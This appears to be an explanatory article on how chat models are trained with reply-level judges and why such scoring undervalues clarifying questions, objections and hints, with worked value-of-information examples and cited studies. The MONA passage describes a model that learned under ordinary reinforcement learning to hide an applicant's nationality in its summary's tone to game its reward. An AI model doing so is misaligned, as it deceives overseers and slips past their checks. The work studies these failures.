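# Judges that score one reply at a time: why clarifying questions lose, and how later turns can be counted

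## How chat models are trained on scores for single replies

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained further to answer people's messages. Its initial training, on a very large body of text, teaches it only to predict what comes next, which is different from doing what a user asks. Developers usually teach it to do what users ask in two steps. They first train the model to imitate examples of good answers, then have it write its own answers and adjust it according to how well those answers score. The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores are based on people's choices between answers. Many developers now get some or all of these choices from another language model.

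In the standard version of this step, each score applies to one reply. A person or a model reads the conversation so far and a candidate reply, then scores the reply before the user responds. A *reply-level judge* is any person or model that scores replies this way. This method usually works well enough for a translation or a sorting function, which can be judged on its own. It works poorly for replies whose value depends on what the user says next, and questions are the clearest example.

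### From a conversation to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, and many later recipes are variations on it. About 40 contractors helped build a set of some 13,000 prompts with good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. For each of another 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, contractors ranked four to nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 *preference pairs*, each consisting of two replies to the same conversation, with one marked as better.

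Preference pairs are the raw material for a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the judges' choices. If reply A has reward r(A) and reply B has reward r(B), a judge prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If replies A and B have equal rewards, each is expected to win half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, A is expected to win about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to predict the recorded choices as well as possible, so a reward is essentially a forecast of which reply a judge would pick. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of contractors whose judgments were not in the training data about 70% of the time, but the contractors agreed with one another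 only about 73% of the time.

The reward model then scores replies in place of the contractors. InstructGPT was trained with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The chat model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to where it started, because the reward model is reliable only on replies that resemble the ones it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues call this set-up a "bandit environment", named after the one-armed bandit. Each episode ends once the model's single reply has been scored, so if the reply is a question, there is no later turn in which it could be answered.

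Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They start from the same objective, which is as much reward as possible minus β times the distance from the starting model, where β sets how strict the penalty is. The ideal model under that objective has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each reply, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale. Turned around, the formula gives the reward of a reply as

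r = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the chat model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit them directly to the preference pairs. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. This method, known as DPO, removes the loop of generating and scoring replies, but a judge still has to label the pairs.

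DPO is now common among models with public weights. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models that use it, and describes more than 200,000 preference pairs of its own, judged by a frontier language model. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a fully open model family, reports between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs, depending on the model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the Olmo data. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected replies from those written by a pool of 23 open models. For another 125,000, the preferred reply comes from a much larger model than the rejected one, and no judge compared them. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn.

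Developers can also use a language model's scores in reinforcement learning without first forming pairs of replies. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports such experiments with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The chat model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 9.

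We can't easily tell how closely this matches the largest commercial models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Developers also train on mathematics and code that a program can check, which doesn't rely on anyone's preferences.

### What the judge sees

A reply-level judge receives the conversation up to the user's latest message and a candidate reply, or several candidates side by side, often with written criteria. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how models come to flatter and agree with users, uses a judge prompt containing the user's message, the generated response and a rubric. The judge's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the whole reward.

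A judge scoring a single reply can't see the user's next message or the final result of the conversation, because neither exists yet. The judge usually also doesn't know what the user wanted but left unsaid. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors might read a prompt differently from what the customer who wrote it meant. They asked contractors to infer the intent as best they could and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of over 40,000 human comparisons from NVIDIA, excluded samples on which annotators disagreed widely, since such disagreement suggested an overly subjective task or an annotator's oversight. Both filters are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they probably also remove some of the requests for which a question would have been the best reply. They don't remove all of them, since contractors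 still marked about 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data as ambiguous.

A judge that scores one reply at a time doesn't have to mark questions down. The guide that Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors for their final evaluations lists asking for clarification, when an instruction is too confusing, as an example of helpful behaviour. A judge can apply a rule like that from the text alone, but it cannot check whether the question would have elicited useful information from that user.

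Collecting comparisons during live conversations solves only part of this problem. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold real conversations with Anthropic's early models. At each turn the worker saw two replies, picked one and continued from it, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. The workers knew what they wanted, but they chose before seeing where either reply led. The conversation never continued from the rejected reply, so the data can't be used to compare the outcomes of the two. The reward model trained on these choices received only the text. For reinforcement learning, 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts came from a language model imitating human queries, so they had no real user behind them.

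### A long history is not a forward-looking score

Preference data can contain multi-turn conversations without taking later turns into account. The conversations in Wang and colleagues' data have 3.5 turns of context on average, and some are much longer, but annotators gave a preference only on the last assistant turn. A judge in that position may read many earlier turns but does not know how the conversation would continue after the reply.

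The earlier turns in such a set can also fit together poorly. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from stored chat logs and had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data. But the users in those logs were responding to what ChatGPT had said, so if a rewritten turn contained a clarifying question, the next user message most likely would not answer it.

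The instructions given to language-model judges can impose the same limit. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of such judges, used a prompt that shows the judge both turns of a two-turn conversation and tells it to focus on the answer to the second question. The first answer serves only as context and gets no credit for setting up the second one well.

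Lambert similarly writes that people normally label the final prompt of a conversation, though in some projects they label every reply. Developers can then unroll one long conversation into many training prompts, each ending where the assistant is about to reply. This produces more scores per conversation, but each score still leaves out the turns after its reply.

### Why developers collect data this way

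Scoring single replies is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a live conversation. A stored prompt and two stored replies can go to any annotator at any time, and thousands can work at once. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, with three to five independent judgements on each sample. Such cross-checks are harder with live conversations, because five people who each continued the same conversation would soon be judging different ones.

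Live collection also needs a running model and a person who both writes the messages and judges the replies. Lambert notes that some developers would rather split those roles, partly because people may favour replies that flatter their own prompts. He says multi-turn collection "is not really practical" if the person who writes a prompt cannot label the replies, since the conversation has to continue in real time.

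Cost is another reason to score single replies, though even that is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine replies at a time, which produced many comparisons for each prompt they read. AI judges save the wages but still need computers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used four GPU nodes for the judges and four for training the chat model. Generating several further turns after every candidate reply would add to these costs.

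### Replies whose benefit comes later

A *clarifying question* asks for information the assistant needs to work out what the user wants. A *direct answer* instead picks one reading of the request and answers it, while a *hedged answer* covers several readings at once. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a request about football, which means different sports to different people. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. Zhang and colleagues speculate that annotators prefer complete but presumptuous answers because a question looks unfinished by comparison, and that models learn to give such answers as a result.

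An objection tells the user that something in the request is wrong. If the fault is a false premise, a judge that scores single replies has a fair chance of catching it. For example, under InstructGPT's evaluation guide, a reply to a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail should refute the premise. If the fault is in the user's plan, much of the benefit of objecting depends on whether the user later reconsiders. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". Their data made this hard to learn because workers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour were told to choose the *more* harmful reply, which left few good responses to imitate in the later turns. This problem is separate from the judge's inability to see what the user does next.

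The remaining case is a reply that is one step in a longer plan. A tutor's hint gives the student less immediate help than a full solution, and its benefit shows a few turns later, if the student finishes the problem alone. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model that aims for the best single reply may draft an introduction and then a conclusion that are each fine separately but have no common thread. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone adds no text to the article, but it may improve the finished piece more than drafting the conclusion right away.

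### Scoring whole conversations, and simulating the user

One way to credit such replies is a *conversation-level score*, which rates the whole conversation by whether the user reached the goal and how much effort it took. Wu and colleagues base theirs on the quality of the final product, a deduction for the amount of text the user had to read and write, and a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was. Under a score like this, a clarifying question incurs a deduction for lengthening the conversation, but makes up for it if the final answer is better. The score requires a complete conversation, however, and during training there is only a candidate reply. Real people could supply the rest, but Wu and colleagues call it "costly and impractical" to sample several continuations from them during training.

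Developers therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that reads the conversation so far and writes a plausible next user message. Wu and colleagues give theirs a goal that the assistant cannot see, and instruct it to match the style of the user's earlier messages and behave as users typically do. A *simulated continuation* is the exchange between the assistant and the simulator that follows a candidate reply. Developers can run several continuations from the same point for each of two rival replies and compare the outcomes, which crowdworkers in a live chat could not do. Zhang and colleagues' simulator writes only the user's response to a clarifying question, based on the request, the question and the answer that this user has in mind. Because every simulated user has a known target, a developer can check the assistant's final answer against it, whereas a reply-level judge would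 have to guess what the user meant.

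## Why a score for one reply undervalues a question

Let h be the conversation so far, m a candidate reply, and r(h, m) the score a reply-level judge gives m. The *action value*, Q(h, m), is the expected final result of the conversation if the assistant sends m now and then carries on as usual. It averages over everything the assistant doesn't know at that point, including what the user wants and will say next.

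Developers want replies with a high Q, but the judge supplies r. Training on r still pushes the model the right way where r ranks the replies to h in the same order as Q. The two numbers don't have to be equal. If the judge scores every reply to h 0.3 too high, it does no harm, because training compares those replies with one another. But where r reverses the order, training pushes the model the wrong way.

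The two rankings probably agree for many requests. They are more likely to differ when one of the replies is a clarifying question, and a small example shows by how much.

### A request with two readings

Suppose that 60% of the people who send a certain request mean one thing by it and 40% mean another. When the assistant knows which reading is right, it answers correctly 90% of the time. A correct answer to the right reading is worth 1 to the user, and any other answer is worth 0. If the assistant asks a clarifying question first, the value drops by 0.1 for the user's time and patience. Assume for now that the conversation ends when the assistant answers.

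If the assistant answers the likelier reading straight away, the expected result is

Q(direct answer) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

If it asks which reading the user has in mind, and the user tells it, the expected result is

Q(question) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

Asking is better by 0.26, but that margin depends on how ambiguous the request is. If the likelier reading has probability p, a direct answer is worth 0.9p and asking is still worth 0.80, so once p passes about 89%, the question wastes the user's time. That threshold rises with the stakes. If a correct answer were worth 10 and the question still subtracted only 0.1, asking would be better until p reached about 99%.

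Now suppose a judge scores each reply on its own. The direct answer is fluent and looks complete, so it gets 0.8. The question contains no answer, so it gets 0.4. These scores are invented to show what happens when r and Q differ. The next section gives measured scores.

Take a model that currently asks half the time. Let x be an adjustable parameter that sets its probability of asking, a, through a = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The slope of the expected score with respect to x is

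a × (1 − a) × (score of the question − score of the direct answer).

With the judge's scores, the slope is 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.10, so training lowers x and the model asks less. With the action values, it is 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.54) = +0.065, so training would make the model ask more. Training on the judge's scores therefore teaches the model to stop asking when asking is clearly better. The mistake also becomes harder to undo, because a model that rarely asks produces few questions to score.

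### Adding up or averaging the judge's scores

One possible fix is to keep the same judge and combine its scores over the whole conversation. Suppose it gives 0.4 to every question and 0.8 to every fluent answer, whether or not the assistant has asked anything first. A second question has no benefit in this example and reduces the conversation's value to the user by another 0.1.

| What the assistant does | Expected result | Sum of scores | Average score |
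|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Asks once, then answers | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Asks twice, then answers | 0.70 | 1.6 | 0.53 |

The sum correctly ranks asking once above answering at once, but only because a longer conversation has more scores to add. Every further question would raise the total again, even a twentieth. The sum would also favour asking if 99% of users meant the same thing. Averaging has the opposite fault, since any question that scores below the answer lowers the average, however useful it is.

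Discounting, which multiplies each later score by a factor γ between 0 and 1, doesn't fix this. Asking and then answering earns 0.4 + 0.8γ, which is more than the 0.8 for answering immediately whenever γ is above 0.5. The same comparison applies to each further question, so however ambiguous the request is, the model should keep asking forever if γ is above 0.5 and never ask if it is below. Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* reports six experiments on learning from a human trainer's rewards, which partly examine how discounting interacts with the general positivity of those rewards.

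Sums are even less reliable when the scores come from a reward model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that adding a constant to every score leaves the fit to the preference data unchanged. Preference pairs only determine differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 0.5 from each score in the example gives the question −0.1 and the answer 0.3. The reward model still predicts the same choices, but the sum now favours answering at once, which scores 0.3, over asking and then answering, which totals 0.2.

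Knox and colleagues studied this bias in gridworlds (simple simulated mazes). Under summed scores, the best policy is to loop forever if an agent can return to where it started with a positive total, and to finish the task if every such loop has a negative total. They compared agents that maximised the sum with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the task called for stopping, predicted which would do better. A chat has no exact loops, but a question that the user answers with "either is fine" leaves the conversation almost where it was.

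### Answering both readings

The assistant could also give a hedged answer that covers every reading. Suppose each extra reading lowers that answer's value by 0.05, because the user has to read past it. With two readings, the hedged answer is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, more than the question's 0.80. With three readings, both are worth 0.80. With ten, the hedged answer is worth 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, so asking is far better, provided that one question is still enough to find out which reading the user meant.

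On these numbers, asking is never the best choice when a request has two readings and the assistant can answer both briefly. Asking makes more sense when there are many readings, when each answer is long, or when the assistant has to act on just one reading. For example, an assistant buying a plane ticket can't sensibly buy one for each possible destination.

### The value of information

In decision theory, the standard measure of a question's worth is its *value of information*, the expected result of acting after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. In the example it is 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the question is worth asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and notes that Rao and Daumé used a version of it in 2018 to rank clarification questions.

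Leaving aside the burden on the user, the value of information can't be negative for an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best available action, because it could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway. Asking helps only if some possible answer would change what the assistant does, and otherwise it burdens the user for no benefit.

The value of information therefore differs from *information gain*, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. A 60/40 split between two readings has about 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If both readings have the same correct answer, asking which one the user meant still removes 0.97 bits, but asking is worth only 0.80, while a direct answer is worth 0.90. An assistant that always asked until it was certain would waste the user's time here.

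*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark called Ask2Decide. It poses each decision as an optimization problem. A solver computes the loss that could result from leaving a given fact unknown, so annotators don't have to judge whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark also includes facts that leave the plan unchanged, as controls.

### Letting an assistant do the calculation

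Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR that makes this comparison while the assistant is running, without any extra training. In their question-answering experiments it worked as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
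2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against each possible meaning. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of answering now.
3. The model drafts five candidate questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it writes the response such a user would give, revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that.
4. The average rating after a question, minus the cost of reading and answering it, is the value of asking. The assistant asks its best question only if that value is higher than the value of answering now.

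Users set the length penalties by saying how many words they are willing to read and write. A message has no penalty up to that limit, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the limit.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several possible intents for each. GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, direct answers scored 0.495, while REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions per conversation and 0.553 with about 5.6. The same assistant scored only 0.619 when it could see the correct answer and paraphrase it, so REVOIR's higher score closed a little under half of the gap between direct answers and that result. A variant designed to pursue information gain asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54.

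A cruder method, which sampled 20 replies and took a vote on whether to ask, was slightly more accurate than REVOIR at its best. It scored 0.564 with about as many questions, though this kind of sampling used up to four times as many tokens. Asking the assistant to think harder was less useful. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to reason before each step, asked very few questions at its higher effort settings, and its accuracy didn't steadily improve.

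The gains were larger on ADAPT, a simulated household where the assistant cooks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences. An assistant that always asked satisfied roughly the same share but asked eleven times as many questions. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56–59%. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

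REVOIR also allows for the conversation to continue after the assistant's answer, since real users can often say "no, I meant the other one". If the user in the worked example always corrects a wrong reading, and each correction carries a penalty of 0.1, a direct answer is worth 0.54 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.86, more than asking. The penalty has to exceed 0.25 for asking to score higher. It may well be that high if the user has to read a long answer to spot the mistake, and it certainly is if the assistant has already deleted the wrong files. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR with the 8B model relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they compared.

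Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. They made a correct diagnosis worth 10 and a correctly guessed animal worth 1, and deducted the same amount for each question. In the diagnosis task, their method led to several more rounds of questions than a rule based on a fixed confidence level. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

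The assistant using the formula did badly when the penalty for each question was high. In the combined guessing and diagnosis task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An assistant with accurate estimates would have stopped before losing that much, so this one must have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. The formula depends on accurate estimates, and both groups ran their tests without live users.

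### A judge that looks ahead

A judge that scores one reply at a time can still account for later turns. Given that the request splits 60/40, it could score the question 0.80 and the direct answer 0.54 after reading a single reply. Then r equals Q, and single-turn training on those scores improves whole conversations. The proof is in the later discussion of how to divide a conversation's score among its turns.

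Knox and colleagues give this objection a precise form. The usual assumption is that people choose between two stretches of behaviour by the reward each one collects. Knox and colleagues think people are more likely to choose by *regret*, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best decisions available. For a single reply, the relevant quantity is the *optimal advantage*,

A\*(h, m) = Q\*(h, m) − V\*(h),

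where Q\* is the action value if the assistant behaves as well as possible from then on, and V\*(h) is the value of the best reply it could give. If the question and the direct answer are the only options in the example, V\* is 0.80. The question has an advantage of 0 and the direct answer has −0.26.

If judges choose this way, the reward model learns to estimate the advantage. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn then has the best policy for the whole conversation. Adding up later scores is unnecessary because the judge has already taken later turns into account. Knox and colleagues use this to reinterpret the training of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other chat models. Treating a long conversation as a series of unrelated single replies makes sense if the scores estimate advantage, but looks unjustified under the usual assumption that they are rewards.

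Knox and several co-authors had earlier found that the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than the usual model. But the 2023 experiments used computer-generated preferences in gridworlds. They show what follows if judges look ahead, but they did not test whether people who label chat replies do.

I think the objection is right about where the fault lies.

Scoring one reply at a time does no harm if the judge's forecast is good, but a good forecast requires facts that the judge usually lacks.

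Optimal advantage assumes that the assistant will make the best possible use of the user's response. A real model might ask which reading the user meant, be told it was the less likely one, and answer the more likely one anyway. Its question would then be worth 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44, less than a direct answer. A judge that overestimates the assistant's skill will reward questions that don't improve its answer.

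The judge also has to notice the ambiguity. An annotator who thinks only of the more likely reading of the request values the direct answer at 0.9 and the question at 0.8, and so would prefer the direct answer even after considering later turns.

This can mislead a whole group of annotators. If their readings split 60/40 like the users', six in ten prefer the direct answer and four prefer the question. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices gives the direct answer a reward about 0.4 higher. Yet the average value across the same ten people is 0.54 for the direct answer and 0.80 for the question. The majority gains only 0.1 from skipping the question and the minority loses 0.8, but a preference pair doesn't record these amounts.

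Simulating the later turns can supply the missing facts, but there is a serious argument for relying on a judge's foresight instead. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry that models trained on outcomes will learn multi-step strategies that score well for reasons no overseer understands. Their method rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later, and ignores what actually happens afterwards.

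In one test of MONA, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, but MONA did not. When the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of running a fixed copy of a model to the end of the task, the model encoded nationality again. A reward from simulated continuations has the same general form, so it could have the same weakness.

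MONA doesn't make up for a judge's poor foresight, though. In a gridworld test, the noisier the overseer's estimates were, the more future steps training had to count to get good results. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, and they note that it can't prevent flattery within a single reply. Clarifying questions can be scored either with a forecast, which may be wrong, or with a simulation, which a model may learn to exploit.

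### Objections and hints

The same comparison works for an objection, with one more unknown. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user's plan has a serious fault. Carrying out the plan is worth 0.9 if it is sound and 0 if it isn't, so going ahead is worth 0.63. Raising the problem costs the user 0.1. If the fault is real, the user changes course with probability s and then gets the full 0.9. Objecting is therefore worth

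0.63 + 0.3 × 0.9 × s − 0.1 = 0.53 + 0.27s,

which beats going ahead when s is above about 37%. A reply-level judge has to guess s.

How well a hint scores depends even more on what counts as the final result. Suppose a student asks for help with an exercise, and the conversation-level score measures only whether the exercise gets finished. The full solution then beats the hint under Q as well as under r, because it finishes the exercise faster and more reliably. The hint scores higher only if the score also counts what the student can do alone afterwards, perhaps on a similar exercise the next day. Even a judge that predicted outcomes perfectly would score the full solution higher if the developer had asked it to predict only whether the exercise gets finished.

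## What judges, preference data and trained models show

The worked example assumed that a judge would give a fluent direct answer 0.8 and a question 0.4. In most measurements, real judges also favor the direct answer, but the gaps are smaller and some of the samples are tiny.

### Scores from language-model judges

The most direct comparison is in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies requests on which people disagree about the best reply. The comparison uses the underspecified prompts in CoCoNot, a test set of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out as written. GPT-4o sorted the replies into hedged answers and clarifying questions, and a language-model judge scored each reply on its own. Hedged answers averaged 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions 6.94.

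The judge may be partly right. In the worked example, a hedged answer to a request with two readings was worth 0.85 and a question 0.80, so a good forecaster would also put hedging slightly ahead. The measured lead is about three times as large, though, and with ten readings the question should win easily. Nobody continued these conversations to see which replies served the user, so we can't tell from the scores how often the judge was wrong. The comparison also leaves out direct answers to a single reading, which are the usual alternative to a question.

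Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar tendency in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to prompts from real conversations. They read the 50 prompts most likely to divide annotators. Eight were underspecified, and in six of those at least one model had asked for clarification. The clarifying reply lost in five of the six. If each outcome were a coin flip, five or more losses would occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself.

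The evidence on refusals is stronger. In 21 of the 50 WildBench prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge favoured compliance every time. On a separate set of pairs where human annotators had disagreed about whether to comply, a judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both replies refused, the judge usually favoured one that proposed a solution and marked down one that simply said it could not help. An objection with an alternative plan may therefore score better than a bare objection, even if it is no more likely to change the user's mind.

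Ambiguous requests also divide the people who label preference data. The same researchers examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of replies, MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs). Excluding pairs where they differed only slightly, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples the researchers checked by hand, about a fifth of the disagreements involved an underspecified prompt that the two replies had interpreted in different but valid ways.

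That kind of disagreement suggests that a clarifying question might help, but ordinary reward models don't capture it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two replies' rewards could identify the pairs annotators disagreed on. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Models that predicted a range of ratings for each reply scored 0.65 at best.

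### Questions in preference data

A judge's bias against questions affects a chat model only if it gets into the training data. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset used to train Zephyr, an open chat model of that year. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The dataset has too many pairs for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

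The difference is modest, though. If questions appeared independently in the two replies of a pair, these shares would mean that a reply with a question beat one without about 42% of the time, a reward difference of about 0.34 under the Bradley–Terry model. Replies to the same prompt probably resemble each other, which would make the true win rate somewhat lower.

If DPO training fully optimized its objective with β at 0.1, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.34 would cut the model's odds of asking by a factor of about 30. A model that had asked half the time would ask about 3% of the time. Real training stops well short of that optimum, and questions differ from other replies in more ways than this one, so the calculation only shows how strongly DPO can amplify a small difference.

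The count is crude because Shaikh and colleagues searched for any question, so an offer of more examples at the end of an answer counts as much as a request for missing information. They also didn't separate ambiguous prompts from clear ones. If weaker models asked more pointless questions, rejected replies would contain more questions even if the judge neither favored nor penalized them.

### Before and after preference training

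Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate the conversations in UltraChat, a set of synthetic demonstrations, and then applied DPO with the UltraFeedback pairs. Each stage made three passes through its data, and they tested ten versions of the model along the way.

The test used 100 emotional-support conversations between crowdworkers. At each of the supporter's turns, the model wrote its own reply to the conversation so far. GPT-4 then classified the replies. A *follow-up question* asks for more about something the speaker has already understood ("Are you happy about the new position?"), while a clarifying question checks what the other person meant. The table gives the share of replies in each class.

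| Who wrote the supporter's replies | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 27.9% | 3.05% |
| Mistral after imitation | 20.0% | 0.47% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 0.93% |
| GPT-3.5, older instruct version | 29.4% | 0.12% |
| GPT-3.5, chat version | 10.8% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 0.35% |

DPO reduced follow-up questions, as the account of short-sighted judges predicts, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Clarifying questions rose from 0.47% to 0.93%. Since 100 conversations contain only about a thousand supporter turns, that is an increase from roughly five replies to roughly nine and could easily be noise.

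DPO most clearly affected where the model asked questions. Shaikh and colleagues measured how often the model and the human supporter used the same kind of reply at the same point, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell as DPO training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying questions. It showed no such trend during the imitation stage.

They found a similar pattern in Archangel, a set of Llama 7B models trained on preferences from real people. PPO lowered the rate of questions and acknowledgements by an average of 7.0% and DPO lowered it by 12.1%. Agreement with the human supporters fell much further, by 39.0% and 42.5%. These averages combine both kinds of question with phrases such as "I see", so they don't isolate the effect on clarifying questions.

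The table also shows that judges aren't the only reason the model asks fewer questions. Before any preference training, the imitation-trained Mistral already asked follow-up questions about 8 percentage points less often than the crowdworkers. DPO widened that gap by another 4 points. For clarifying questions, the whole shortfall was there before DPO.

Models likely ask few questions partly because the demonstrations they learn from contain few. Only 11.83% of the samples in UltraChat contained any question from the assistant. When a model rarely asks, even a judge that scores questions correctly has few to reward. Correcting the scores could therefore be slow to change the model's behavior unless questions are also added to the demonstrations.

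The fall between the two GPT-3.5 versions is striking but harder to interpret, because OpenAI trained the chat version by a newer procedure and didn't release the data. Outsiders can't tell whether preference data, demonstrations or something else caused the fall.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

More recent work suggests that chat models often fail to ask even when they can tell that a request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which had several valid readings. For example, one asks who played Annie without saying in which film. Most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when the models were simply given the question to answer, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases.

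Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question is answerable. They attribute how rarely the models ask in general to training that rewards replies annotators find helpful, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. They also prompted the models to answer the question directly, and the models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, were fairly old by 2026.

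How often a model asks evidently depends a lot on the setting. GPT-4.1 was one of the models that almost never asked in that experiment. Yet *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of when models ask and when they stop, ranked it second, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, for how close it came to the best possible result over the whole conversation. Both tests used factual questions. A low rate of clarifying questions is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability to ask them well.

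### What early answers cost

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when they receive information gradually. They took 600 complete instructions from benchmarks and split each into small pieces. For example, they split a mathematics problem about making snowballs into an opening question and separate messages saying how fast the snowballs are made, how many are needed and how fast they melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries.

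Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the text wasn't the problem. Most of the drop came from lower reliability. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, while its best runs declined much less. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which Laban and colleagues think gave them more room for unfounded assumptions.

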